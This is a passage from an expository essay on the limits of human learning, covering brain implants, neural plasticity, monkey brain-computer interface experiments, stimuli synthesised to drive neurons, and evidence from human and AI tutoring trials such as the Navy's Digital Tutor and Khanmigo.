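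Chunking eases the earlier worry about explanations with too many parts to hold in mind. A physicist can think about a hard theory without a larger working memory if years of study have grouped its parts into a few chunks. But those chunks won't help her with contract law, so she has to learn new ones for each new field.

### Talking compared with implants

Elon Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" when communicating with computers, and that his company Neuralink exists to solve it with a high-capacity brain implant. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second, and say he "could just use a telephone". The implants they discuss were slower than that. One turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the speed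 of a fast typist.

Newer devices can read much more. In *SONIC*, researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep and recovered over 200 bits per second about the tones from implants in the auditory cortex, a higher rate than human speech carries. But that information came from the loudspeaker. The experiment measured how well the implants could read the brain's response to the tones, and it doesn't show that a sheep or a person could think any faster.

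*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) argues that more electrodes would not by themselves speed up thought. An implant can record more neurons, and a computer can extract more from the recording, but the person still has to form an intention and confirm that it is the one they mean. Better implants would bring real gains at first, especially for people with paralysis, but then the person would become the slowest part of the system. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

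Teaching through an implant would run into related problems. In Jiang's example, copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another wouldn't be enough, because the pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. The second pianist would still have to practise, though stimulation might speed this up.

If Jiang is right, a faster connection to the same brain would bring little extra learning, so a superintelligence limited to speech and pictures gives up less than it seems to. The argument has two gaps. First, Jiang accepts that people's inner thought may run faster than their behaviour reveals, and leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract concepts directly into memory. Second, the argument applies only to implants that carry information in and out. An implant that let someone hold 40 chunks in mind instead of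 four, which no teacher has ever achieved by talking, would change the thinking itself.

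## What experience can change in the brain

An implant like that would add something new to the brain, but a teacher has to rely on plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections through experience. Plasticity allows an illiterate adult to learn to read, but it changes some features of the brain almost not at all, and some of the changes it does make take weeks or years.

### From minutes to years

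Neurons communicate by sending electrical pulses along nerve fibres to synapses, the junctions where they release chemicals that make other neurons more or less likely to fire. The quickest learning happens at these junctions. When one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the synapse between them can grow stronger within minutes, because the receiving neuron adds receptors for the chemical. The change fades within hours unless the cells make new proteins to maintain it.

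Neurons can also form new synapses. In 2009, Xu and colleagues watched the motor cortex of living mice as they learned to reach through a slit for a seed. New dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit, appeared within an hour of the first training session. Over the following weeks, the mice lost enough older spines to return the total to its starting level, but many of the new ones lasted long after training ended.

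Myelin, the fatty insulation around many nerve fibres, takes longer to change. It makes pulses travel faster. McKenzie and colleagues (2014) found that mice that couldn't make new myelin-producing cells had trouble learning to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. In people, Scholz and colleagues (2009) found that six weeks of juggling practice changed the brain's white matter, which consists mostly of insulated fibres. Their scans couldn't show whether the myelin itself had changed.

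Other changes build up over years. Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed 79 trainee taxi drivers in London, who have to memorise about 25,000 streets. Three to four years later, the 39 who had qualified had more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation. The trainees who failed showed no such change, and neither did people who had never trained. The groups had looked alike at the start, so the training probably caused the change. The qualified drivers also did worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, possibly because of the training.

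A tutor can state a fact in seconds, and the pupil may need only small changes at existing synapses to remember it. Becoming fluent in a skill takes many rounds of change, some of which have to wait while cells build new parts. No one has measured how much learning time is due to this construction and how much to poor explanations, which a superintelligence could fix.

### How reading reuses the brain

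People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have produced a brain area for reading. Each reader has to adapt areas that evolved to do something else.

In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten had never learned to read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. The better a person could read, the more strongly written sentences activated a patch of the left visual cortex called the visual word form area. Good readers also responded more strongly to spoken sentences, with nearly double the activity in one area that processes speech sounds. Most of these changes also appeared in the people who had learned to read as adults.

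The visual word form area responded slightly less to faces in people who could read, which suggests that reading had taken over some of its capacity. But Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) found no such reduction among about 90 adults in India, so it is unclear whether reading takes capacity from anything else.

Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections between the visual cortex and the rest of the brain at five predicted where each child's word area would be at eight. Reading seems to use long-range wiring that is already there.

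Learning to read shows how much communication alone can change an adult brain. The teacher explains a few dozen rules about letters and sounds, and with practice the pupil processes all later text, and even speech, differently. If a superintelligence invented another skill as widely useful as reading, existing brain circuits would have to be able to perform it.

### What stays much the same in adults

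An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and teaching adds very few, if any. Researchers can estimate the age of human neurons because nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s briefly raised the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and a cell's DNA preserves the level from the year the cell formed. They have found that neurons in the cortex are about as old as the person.

The hippocampus may be an exception. Spalding and colleagues (2013) used the same method to estimate that each person's two hippocampi together gain about 1,400 neurons a day. Over 50 years that comes to

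1,400 × 365 × 50 ≈ 26 million

or 0.03% of the brain's neurons, and many of them only replace others that die. Some researchers who have looked for new neurons in adult brains have found hardly any.

Experience also does little to change the brain's basic signalling speed. New myelin can make particular fibres faster, but even the fastest carry pulses at only about 100 metres per second. A neuron also needs a moment to recover after each pulse, so it can rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and no known form of practice removes either limit.

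The long-range wiring is fixed early too. The main bundles of fibres between distant areas form mostly before birth, and they barely grow back if an injury cuts them in adulthood. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) re-examines ten well-known cases in which a brain area seemed to take on a new job, for instance after blindness or the loss of a hand. It argues that the brain had instead strengthened abilities that those areas already had in a weaker form. If this is right, even going blind or losing a hand doesn't give a brain area a new function, so a course of lessons is unlikely to.

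### An extra year of school

People who spent longer at school have visibly different brains on average, as we would expect if one year of teaching reshaped the brain on a large scale. But they also differ in their genes and family backgrounds, which could explain the difference. In *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, Judd and Kievit (2025) found a way to separate these causes.

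In September 1972, Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. Children born from September 1957 onwards had to stay another year, while those born just before then could still leave at 15. The two groups were otherwise much the same, so a sudden difference between their brains would be an effect of the extra schooling. Judd and Kievit looked for such a difference in the UK Biobank, a health study that has scanned tens of thousands of people, using scans taken roughly 46 years after the reform.

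They registered their analysis in advance and tested six measures of the whole brain, including total volume and the surface area and thickness of the cortex. A typical test used about 5,100 people born within two or three years of the cutoff. None of the six measures jumped at the cutoff, and neither did any measure of 66 regions of the cortex, 27 bundles of fibres or 18 deeper structures. But people with more years of education had a larger cortical surface, even among those born within a few months of the cutoff. Researchers who had seen only that correlation could easily have mistaken it for an effect of schooling.

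The result is weaker than it looks, because most pupils would have stayed on anyway. Judd and Kievit estimate that the law kept only about 10% of the people in their sample at school. If the extra year increased some measure by 0.2 SD in those people, the average for everyone born after the cutoff would rise by only 0.02 SD. With 5,100 people, chance typically produces a difference of at least 0.03 SD between the two groups, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. The assessment that accompanies *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* calls the finding convincing, but notes that it concerns just one additional year.

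Schooling does raise scores on intelligence tests, so something in the brain must change, at least for a while. Judd and Kievit suggest that the cortex may expand while a person acquires a skill and return to its usual size within months, leaving permanent changes too fine for an ordinary scanner to detect. The mice that gained new spines and lost old ones fit this idea. If they are right, a superintelligence could greatly improve someone's thinking without any change showing on an ordinary brain scan.

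### Monkeys that steered a cursor

Electrodes can reveal finer changes than a scanner. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) used them to test which new patterns of activity a brain can learn to produce. They recorded from 85 to 91 sites in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm, in each of two rhesus monkeys. A computer turned the activity into the movement of a cursor, and the monkeys had to steer it from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. Their hands hardly moved. The experimenters chose the rule for turning activity into movement, so they knew exactly which patterns would succeed.

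Neurons don't vary independently. Suppose there are only three neurons, A, B and C, and that A and C always speed up together because they share an input. On a graph with one axis for each neuron's firing rate, the activity will stay close to a flat sheet on which A and C are equal. Sadtler and colleagues call this sheet the intrinsic manifold. In their monkeys it had about 10 dimensions, although the recordings could have varied in 85 or more.

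Say the cursor normally moves right when A and C speed up, and moves up when B does. The experimenters can change this rule in two ways:

- **Within the manifold.** B now moves the cursor right, while A and C move it up. The monkey has to learn what each pattern does, but it can already produce all the patterns it needs.
- **Outside the manifold.** The cursor now moves right only when A fires faster than C. The monkey needs a pattern that its wiring hardly ever produces.

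On a typical day, a monkey made 250 or 400 attempts with the familiar rule and then 400 or 600 with a new one. In more than 40 sessions with a rule inside the manifold, the monkeys generally regained good control. In more than 50 sessions with a rule outside it, they improved little or not at all. When the familiar rule came back after a rule inside the manifold, the monkeys were briefly clumsy, as people are when they readjust after learning something new. They weren't clumsy after a rule outside it, which suggests that they had learned very little in those sessions.

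Sadtler and colleagues made sure that the outside-manifold rules weren't harder for some other reason. Both kinds of rule disrupted the monkeys' control equally at first, lay equally far from the familiar rule and required similar changes in the behaviour of individual neurons.

Later work looked at how the monkeys learned the easier rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018), the monkeys reused existing patterns and attached them to new movements. They didn't strengthen these patterns even when this would have helped.

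### What a week of practice added

Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) allowed more time for the task. They recorded from about 90 sites and again chose a rule that required patterns the animal didn't have. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that after a week of practice, with "a bit of coaching along the way", the monkey could control the cursor. New patterns had appeared in its motor cortex. The computer moved the cursor using only the activity of the recorded neurons, so the new patterns must have caused the improvement.

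Two computer models offer different reasons why this takes days. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (Wärnberg and Kumar, 2019) attributes it to the amount of rewiring. The simulated networks could take on a new rule within the manifold with almost no change to their connections, while a rule outside it required about as much change as building an unrelated network.

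In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) attribute the difficulty of learning outside-manifold rules to the quality of the feedback. When every simulated neuron received an accurate signal about its own errors, their network learned both kinds of rule equally well, with similar amounts of rewiring. The outside-manifold rules became harder to learn when the signal was noisy or reached only some of the neurons. When the network had to learn the feedback signal itself, it failed at those rules unless training introduced them in small steps.

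If learning something takes a week because the brain needs that long to rebuild its connections, a superintelligent teacher's better lessons won't save much time. If it takes a week because finding the right changes takes that long, a well-chosen series of exercises might make it much quicker. Even then, no teacher could match the model's perfect feedback, which would require giving each neuron its own error signal.

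Changing the order of the patterns may be harder still. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) describes an experiment in which monkeys had to reverse a natural sequence of neural activity or deviate from it. They couldn't do either, even after extended practice. They could see on a screen what they had to do and would have earned a reward, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025) concludes that these sequences can't change rapidly, which leaves open whether months of training would change them.

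New patterns of brain activity can last once learned. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009) found that the activity an animal uses to control an artificial device becomes stable with practice, easy to recall, and resistant to interference from other learning.

There is less evidence from people, but it also shows practice changing neural activity over weeks. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed man who typed by trying to move his fingers while implants read the activity of his neurons. His speed rose from 34 to 91 characters a minute over seven sessions. The computer became no better at reading his intentions, so most of the gain probably came from his own learning. As he improved, his patterns of neural activity became more compact.

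### From motor cortex to reasoning

No one has done a similar experiment on reasoning, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present. The experimenters knew which patterns would move the cursor because they had written the rule, but no one knows which patterns in a person's brain amount to understanding a proof.

Sadtler and colleagues speculate that combining familiar ideas in a new way may require only patterns inside the manifold, while creating a really new idea may require patterns outside it. Aaron Batista, who led the work with Byron Yu, told the NICHD, the US institute that helped fund it, that the brain seems to limit "the speed with which we learn new things".

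Some of this probably applies to reasoning. The activity of neurons varies together in many parts of the brain, and all learning depends on synapses that change at a limited rate. People probably learn a completely new way of thinking more slowly than they reuse a familiar one. Similarly, teachers know that pupils learn faster when new material builds on something they understand.

Even so, broad experience doesn't always help. *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* (Chang, Perich and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulated networks that had learned several movements adapted faster to a small change in one of them than networks that had learned only that one. The advantage disappeared when the change didn't fit the way the earlier movements were organised, and large changes could be harder for networks that had learned more movements. If people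 resemble these networks, which learned at most four movements, a superintelligence that planned years of lessons might gain a lot by choosing the early ones well.

The monkeys' timetable is much less likely to carry over to people. A monkey has to find the right pattern by trial and error, while a teacher can tell a person what to try. The experiments also give no reason to think that some ideas are permanently out of reach. Monkeys learned to produce within a week patterns they couldn't produce in an afternoon, so the limit Sadtler and colleagues found was mostly on how quickly the monkeys could learn.

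### Images made to drive chosen neurons

A superintelligence might also try to bypass a learner's understanding by designing sights or sounds that put particular neurons into a desired state. Researchers can already do this to a small extent.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, worked with macaque monkeys and recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual system that responds to features such as curves and textures. The method had three steps:

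1. They showed the monkeys 640 pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, and recorded the response at each site.
2. They used an artificial neural network to build a model that predicted each site's response to any picture.
3. They had a computer adjust the pixels of a new image until the model predicted the response they wanted, and showed the result to the monkeys.

Some images were meant to make one site as active as possible, and they typically drove it about 40% above the highest level any of the natural pictures had produced. Others were meant to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, which worked less well but still gave the experimenters a good deal of control. The images look like swirling textures to a person.

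These effects are brief. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, counts the pulses over a tenth of a second, starting 70 milliseconds after the image appears. Bashivan told Medical Xpress (2019) that similar images might one day help people with mood disorders, if researchers had a good model of the neurons involved. That would be a treatment for illness, and no one has yet shown that it works.

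Several teams refined the technique in 2026. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a computer shows a monkey a batch of images, records which ones make a chosen neuron fire most, and uses the results to generate the next batch. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* identifies images that suppress V4 neurons as well as images that excite them. In mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes sets of different images that all excite the same neuron. Randomly altered images produced only 55% as much activity, even though they were closer, pixel by pixel, to the image that excites the neuron most. These experiments concern what makes neurons fire and give no evidence that an animal sees, remembers or decides better afterwards.

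### Sentences chosen to excite or quiet the language areas

Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers used the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an early large language model, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language areas of the left hemisphere. They then searched about 1.8 million other sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted activation and the 250 with the lowest, and showed them to new participants.

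As predicted, the sentences chosen to excite the language areas produced about 86% more activity than the original sentences, and the ones chosen to quiet them produced about 98% less.

But higher activity in the language areas didn't mean better thinking. The sentences that lowered activity were plain ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Those that raised it tended to have odd grammar or surprising meanings, like "Buy sell signals remains a particular." They probably raised activity because they were hard to understand. A teacher who tried only to maximise this activity would therefore write bad prose.

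### Flicker at 40 cycles a second

Flickering light is a cruder tool, but researchers have tested it for much longer periods. In 2016, Iaccarino and colleagues exposed mice bred to develop Alzheimer's disease to an hour of light flickering 40 times a second. They reported that this roughly halved amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease, in the visual cortex. Soula and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat this and found no reliable reduction.

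In a trial published in 2024, Hajós and colleagues gave people with Alzheimer's disease an hour of flickering light and pulsing sound every day for six months. Compared with patients who received a sham treatment, they kept more of their everyday abilities and lost less brain volume, but they did no better on the trial's main measures of decline. The trial was too small to settle whether the treatment works. Even if it does slow the disease, that wouldn't show that it can improve a healthy mind.

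### From brief activity to lasting ability

Most changes in brain activity do not produce a useful skill. No known study has shown a lasting gain in ability from images made to activate particular neurons, from sentences chosen to excite the language areas, or from 40 Hz flicker in healthy people.

The alpha-rhythm flicker described earlier came closer, since it made people learn a visual task faster, but they still had to practise it. Feedback from a brain scanner has done slightly more. In 2011, Shibata and colleagues asked ten people to make a disc on a screen grow by somehow controlling their own brain activity. Without telling them, the researchers made the disc larger whenever activity in the early visual cortex resembled its response to stripes at one particular angle. After five or ten days, the participants had become better at recognising stripes at that angle, but not at other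 angles, although they hadn't seen any stripes during the training.

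## How far better teaching can take knowledge and skill

Shibata's participants spent up to ten days getting slightly better at recognising stripes at one angle. A good teacher can teach far more in that time with explanations, examples and practice, and a superintelligence would probably rely on the same methods. How much it could teach people depends on how much better teaching can get than an ordinary lesson. Most of the evidence on this comes from one-to-one tutoring.

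### What an ideal tutor does

Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. An ideal tutor would do five things, in this order:

1. Find out what the pupil believes. The tutor asks how she got 2/5, and she says she added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. A pupil who had merely made a slip would need different help.
2. Choose the next example. The tutor sets 1/2 + 1/2. Her rule gives 2/4, which is one half, but she knows that two halves make a whole.
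3. Require an attempt. She works out the answer before the tutor explains anything.
4. Correct the specific error. The tutor asks how two halves could add up to only a half, then shows her why the pieces have to be the same size before she can count them together.
5. Space the reviews. She adds fractions again a few days later, and again a few weeks after that.

Making her try first helps because recalling something strengthens the memory of it. In 2006, Roediger and Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either read it again or write down what they remembered. A week later, the students who had written from memory recalled 56% of the ideas, and those who had reread the passage recalled 42%.

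The best time for a review depends on how long the pupil needs to remember the material. Cepeda and colleagues (2008) taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, who reviewed them once and took a test later. When the test came a week after the review, the best time to review was about one to three days after the first lesson. When it came a year after the review, the best time was about three to five weeks after the lesson. Even a tutor who schedules reviews perfectly therefore has to spread them over days or weeks.

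A teacher with 30 pupils can't go through these steps with each of them. *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring* (Fletcher, 2018) cites research in which the slowest pupils took about four times as long as the fastest to reach the same goals in primary-school mathematics. Any single pace will bore some pupils and be too fast for others.

### How much the choice of examples can save

The second step can make an enormous difference, at least for an ideal learner. Suppose 1,000 cards lie face down in a row. Their hidden sides are white up to some point and black after it, and the learner has to find exactly where the colour changes.

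If she turns over cards at random, putting each one back, she can't be certain until she has seen both the last white card and the first black one. It takes her 500 draws on average to find one of the two, and 1,000 more to find the other:

1,000/2 + 1,000/1 = 1,500

She does much better if she can choose the cards. Each time, she can turn over the middle card of the stretch that must contain the boundary, which halves the possibilities. The colour could change in 999 places, and ten halvings are enough to distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so she needs about 10 cards.

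A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, the last white card and the first black one. With a million cards, the learner would need 1.5 million random examples or about 20 she chose herself, but still only two from the teacher.

The same pattern holds if she only has to get close to the boundary. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of random examples she needs grows in proportion to the precision, while the number of questions she chooses herself grows only with the logarithm of the precision. To be twice as precise, she needs about twice as many random examples but only one more question. A teacher needs two examples at any precision (*An Overview of Machine Teaching*, 2018).

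*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) suggests that the same theory could be used to design the best lessons for human students, given a good psychological model of how they learn. But people would gain much less than the ideal learner.

The two examples work only because the learner already knows that there is a single boundary, with white on the left. Without that knowledge, she would learn only the colours of two cards. In most subjects, a lot of teaching goes into preparing pupils to learn from a perfect example.

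People also forget and misread. If someone has seen only two cards and misremembers one, she can't correct the mistake from anything else she has seen, so the teacher has to repeat and check.

The cards on either side of the boundary may also be the hardest to tell apart. In a course on reading X-rays, they would be the faintest tumour and the harmless shadow that most resembles one, and a beginner might see no difference. Starting with obvious cases and working towards the boundary makes more sense. A real subject also contains many boundaries. If a medical specialty had 5,000 unrelated distinctions, teaching each with two examples would take 10,000 examples, not counting reviews.

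A tutor can allow for some of this by keeping track of what the learner knows. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) describes a program that teaches people to sort images into categories. During the lesson, the program updates its estimate of each person's knowledge and picks images to reduce the mistakes it predicts that person will make.

### Bloom's two standard deviations

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutor did two standard deviations better than pupils in an ordinary class. As Fletcher explains, a gain of that size would take an average pupil to about the 98th percentile. Since few schools can afford a tutor for every pupil, Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. People still call this challenge the "2 sigma problem", after the symbol for the standard deviation.

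Bloom's figure came from small experiments by two of his doctoral students, in which pupils studied an unfamiliar topic for about three weeks and then took a test. The tutored pupils also had regular quizzes and had to correct their mistakes before moving on. Pupils who had similar quizzes and corrections in a class of about 30 gained about 1 SD, so perhaps half of the effect came from the quizzes and corrections rather than the tutor.

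Later reviews found smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring programmes in randomised trials at about 0.3 SD. That is one of the largest effects in education, but less than a sixth of Bloom's.

Computer tutors that predate today's chatbots did surprisingly well. Fletcher reports that Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of 27 studies found an average gain of 0.59 SD, and that a 2016 review of 50 tutors, by James Kulik and Fletcher himself, found 0.66. But results in the second review ranged from −0.34 to 3.18 SD and depended heavily on the kind of test. The average gain was about 0.7 SD on tests that researchers or teachers wrote for the course, but only about 0.1 on standardised tests.

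VanLehn also found that more detailed guidance didn't help more. Programs that responded to each step of a pupil's working raised scores by 0.76 SD on average, while programs that broke the steps down further raised them by only 0.40. Fletcher suggests that pupils may have had to think harder when they got less help. If so, a superintelligence would sometimes teach best by giving less help.

These averages describe typical tutors, so the best results so far are a better guide to what a superintelligence might achieve.

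### The Navy's Digital Tutor

People learning on the job can only practice on the problems that happen to come up. A technician may wait years to see a rare fault, while a tutor can set one today and a similar one tomorrow. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) mentions Sherlock, a program that trained US Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment. With 20 to 25 hours of training, the technicians improved on rare and difficult faults about as much as they would have in four years of work.

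DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, set out to turn new Navy recruits into expert computer technicians in 16 weeks. The developers auditioned specialists by having each one tutor a student for half an hour, then chose 24 to teach a complete course, almost all of it one to one. They recorded the sessions and built a program, the Digital Tutor, that imitated the tutors. About half of the development money went on finding the tutors and running their course.

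The recruits practised on the same systems that Navy ships use. The program followed each recruit's steps and chose problems to fill gaps in their knowledge. It separated typing errors from misunderstandings, and asked recruits to explain both their right and wrong answers. It rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint. Recruits who mastered a topic early got harder problems until the time for that topic was up. The program could hold only a limited conversation, and called a human instructor when it could not proceed. Recruits used it for six hours a day and then spent two hours in a study hall with an instructor.

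In 2012, Fletcher and Morrison's institute compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week course of classes and laboratory work, and with 12 sailors who had an average of 9.6 years' experience. These were the main results:

| | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom course, 35 weeks | Experienced sailors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
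| Faults solved, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 100 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per problem | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Interview rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

On the written test, the Digital Tutor group scored 3.5 SD above the classroom group and 3.1 SD above the experienced sailors. For finding faults, the effects were 8.0 and 4.2 SD, but these figures exaggerate the difference. The sailors worked in teams of three, so each group had only four scores, and combining people into teams evens out individual differences, which makes the SD smaller and the effect size larger. A safer comparison is that the Digital Tutor teams solved twice as many problems as the experienced teams in the same two and a half days.

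This is a large gain by the standard set out earlier, because novices overtook experienced people within months using software far less capable than today's AI.

The software wasn't clearly better than the human tutors it copied. Those tutors had taught an earlier group of 12 recruits for 15 of the 16 weeks, and that group scored 2.1 SD above experienced sailors on a written test. On the parts of the test that both groups took, the human-taught recruits averaged 144 points and the Digital Tutor recruits 158, but with 12 people in each group that difference could easily be chance. So the project mostly showed how much excellent human tutors can achieve with a well-planned course and plenty of time.

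The groups were small, and they came from existing courses and ships, not from random assignment. But the comparison didn't obviously favour the Digital Tutor. The classroom group were the first 12 in a class of 30 to graduate after passing a certification exam, and commanders had picked the experienced sailors as especially capable. The Digital Tutor group scored slightly lower than both other groups on the military's test of general ability.

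The written test probably favoured recent trainees, because it covered a wide range of up-to-date knowledge and sailors on large ships often specialise. The practical problems are harder to dismiss, because they came from about 20,000 real requests for help that ships had sent to experts on shore.

In the interviews, a rating of 5 meant that a person knew as much as the examiners, who were senior technicians. One recruit who started with no experience received that rating three times, but the Digital Tutor group's average was 2.65. Most of them had surpassed good working technicians but were not close to the top of the field.

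The Digital Tutor was also expensive to build and run. Fletcher and Morrison estimate that the classroom course would still cost about 62% more per sailor, but they include the cost of seven years of on-the-job training to bring classroom graduates up to the level of the Tutor's graduates. Without those seven years, the case that the Tutor saves money would be much weaker.

A later version taught military veterans looking for civilian jobs. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017) reports that 97 of 100 finished the 18-week course, and that those who sought work started on an average of $73,000 a year, about what technicians with three to five years' experience earned. These results are encouraging, but they compare the veterans' pay with typical salaries, not with the pay of similar veterans who took a different course.

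The Digital Tutor group learned more in 16 weeks than the classroom group did in a full-time course 2.2 times as long, so the Digital Tutor was more than 2.2 times as fast as a classroom. No one measured how many more weeks of classes the classroom group would have needed to catch up, so the exact speed-up is unknown. The experienced sailors' 9.6 years is about 31 times as long as 16 weeks, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster the Digital Tutor made learning, because they had spent most of those years doing their jobs.

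### How much pupils use AI tutors

Today's AI tutors can discuss almost any school subject in ordinary language, which the Digital Tutor couldn't do. Yet gains were below 0.3 SD in most of the school trials from 2025 and 2026. One reason is that many pupils hardly talk to the tutors.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen year groups, pupils who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on the Khan Academy website, where they could open an AI tutor called Khanmigo with one click. It gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. Over a school year, these pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more than pupils in the other year groups.

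When the typical pupil made mistakes in an exercise, they sent Khanmigo a message only 17% of the time. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and many of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but pupils sent no more messages than before. The overall gain was about what we would expect from Khan Academy exercises without AI, based on earlier research.

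In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises another of the trial's figures, 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. He has a point, because the lower figures include pupils who had left the remedial sessions. But calculating 0.14 requires assuming that those pupils got no lasting benefit, and the figure still doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the exercises.

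A second trial in the same district isolated the effect of the AI tutor. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils to practice software with or without an AI tutor. After a mistake, pupils with the AI tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right. A week later, there was only marginal evidence that they had learned more, and it came mainly from pupils who also had to master each exercise before moving on.

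*Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes trials in which primary schools set aside time for an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of the children left to use it on their own never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

### What the comparison group does

A tutor also looks better when the alternative is worse. In Tennessee, the other year groups had small remedial classes, and in 14 of the 18 schools they used practice software too. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. For eight weeks, pupils in half of the classes spent about half of their lessons working in pairs with Google's AI, Gemini, while the others had their usual lessons. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD on a test that an independent organisation wrote to match the curriculum. The 95% confidence interval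 runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly half an SD.

The teachers planned these lessons, introduced them and led a discussion afterwards, so the result applies to teachers and AI working together. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

Hours of use explain only part of the difference between the two trials. Pupils in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, while those in Tennessee averaged about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the second year and spent little of that time talking to Khanmigo. Per hour, the gain was about 0.016 SD in Sierra Leone and 0.007 in Tennessee. The Navy recruits spent far longer with the Digital Tutor, roughly 480 hours. But time can't fully explain their success, because the classroom group had even more hours.

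People who report these results often convert them into years of schooling, which makes them harder to compare. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the eight-week gain of 0.258 SD as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so high because pupils in poorer countries usually learn only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. In a country where pupils learn 0.3 SD a year, the same gain would equal about ten months of progress.

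Sometimes the comparison group studies less. Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* discusses a six-week trial in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.23 SD in English. The AI sessions took place after school, in addition to normal lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours.

### Choosing problems that keep people working

A trial in Taipei isolated one of the ideal tutor's steps, choosing the next problem. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 770 high-school students through a five-month Python programming course. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the problems for the rest.

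The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling, partly from how many serious attempts each problem took and how well the student used the chatbot. Before each new problem, it simulated many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and gave the student the first problem in that sequence.

In a written exam without devices, the students who got personalised problems scored 0.15 SD higher. The beginners among them gained 0.215 SD, while those who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

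Both groups in Taipei completed about the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report says students with personalised problems spent about three minutes longer on each, roughly doubling their practice time. Chung and colleagues calculate that the extra time and effort could account for nearly the whole gain, though they can't rule out other explanations. The algorithm seems to have worked mainly by setting problems that students were willing to struggle with, rather than by letting them learn from fewer examples, as a good choice of examples does in the card example.

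These students were also unusually willing to start with. They had volunteered for a course that could help them get into university, and many had highly educated parents. The same algorithm might do less for less willing students, or more if its main effect is on motivation.

### How closely the test matches the lesson

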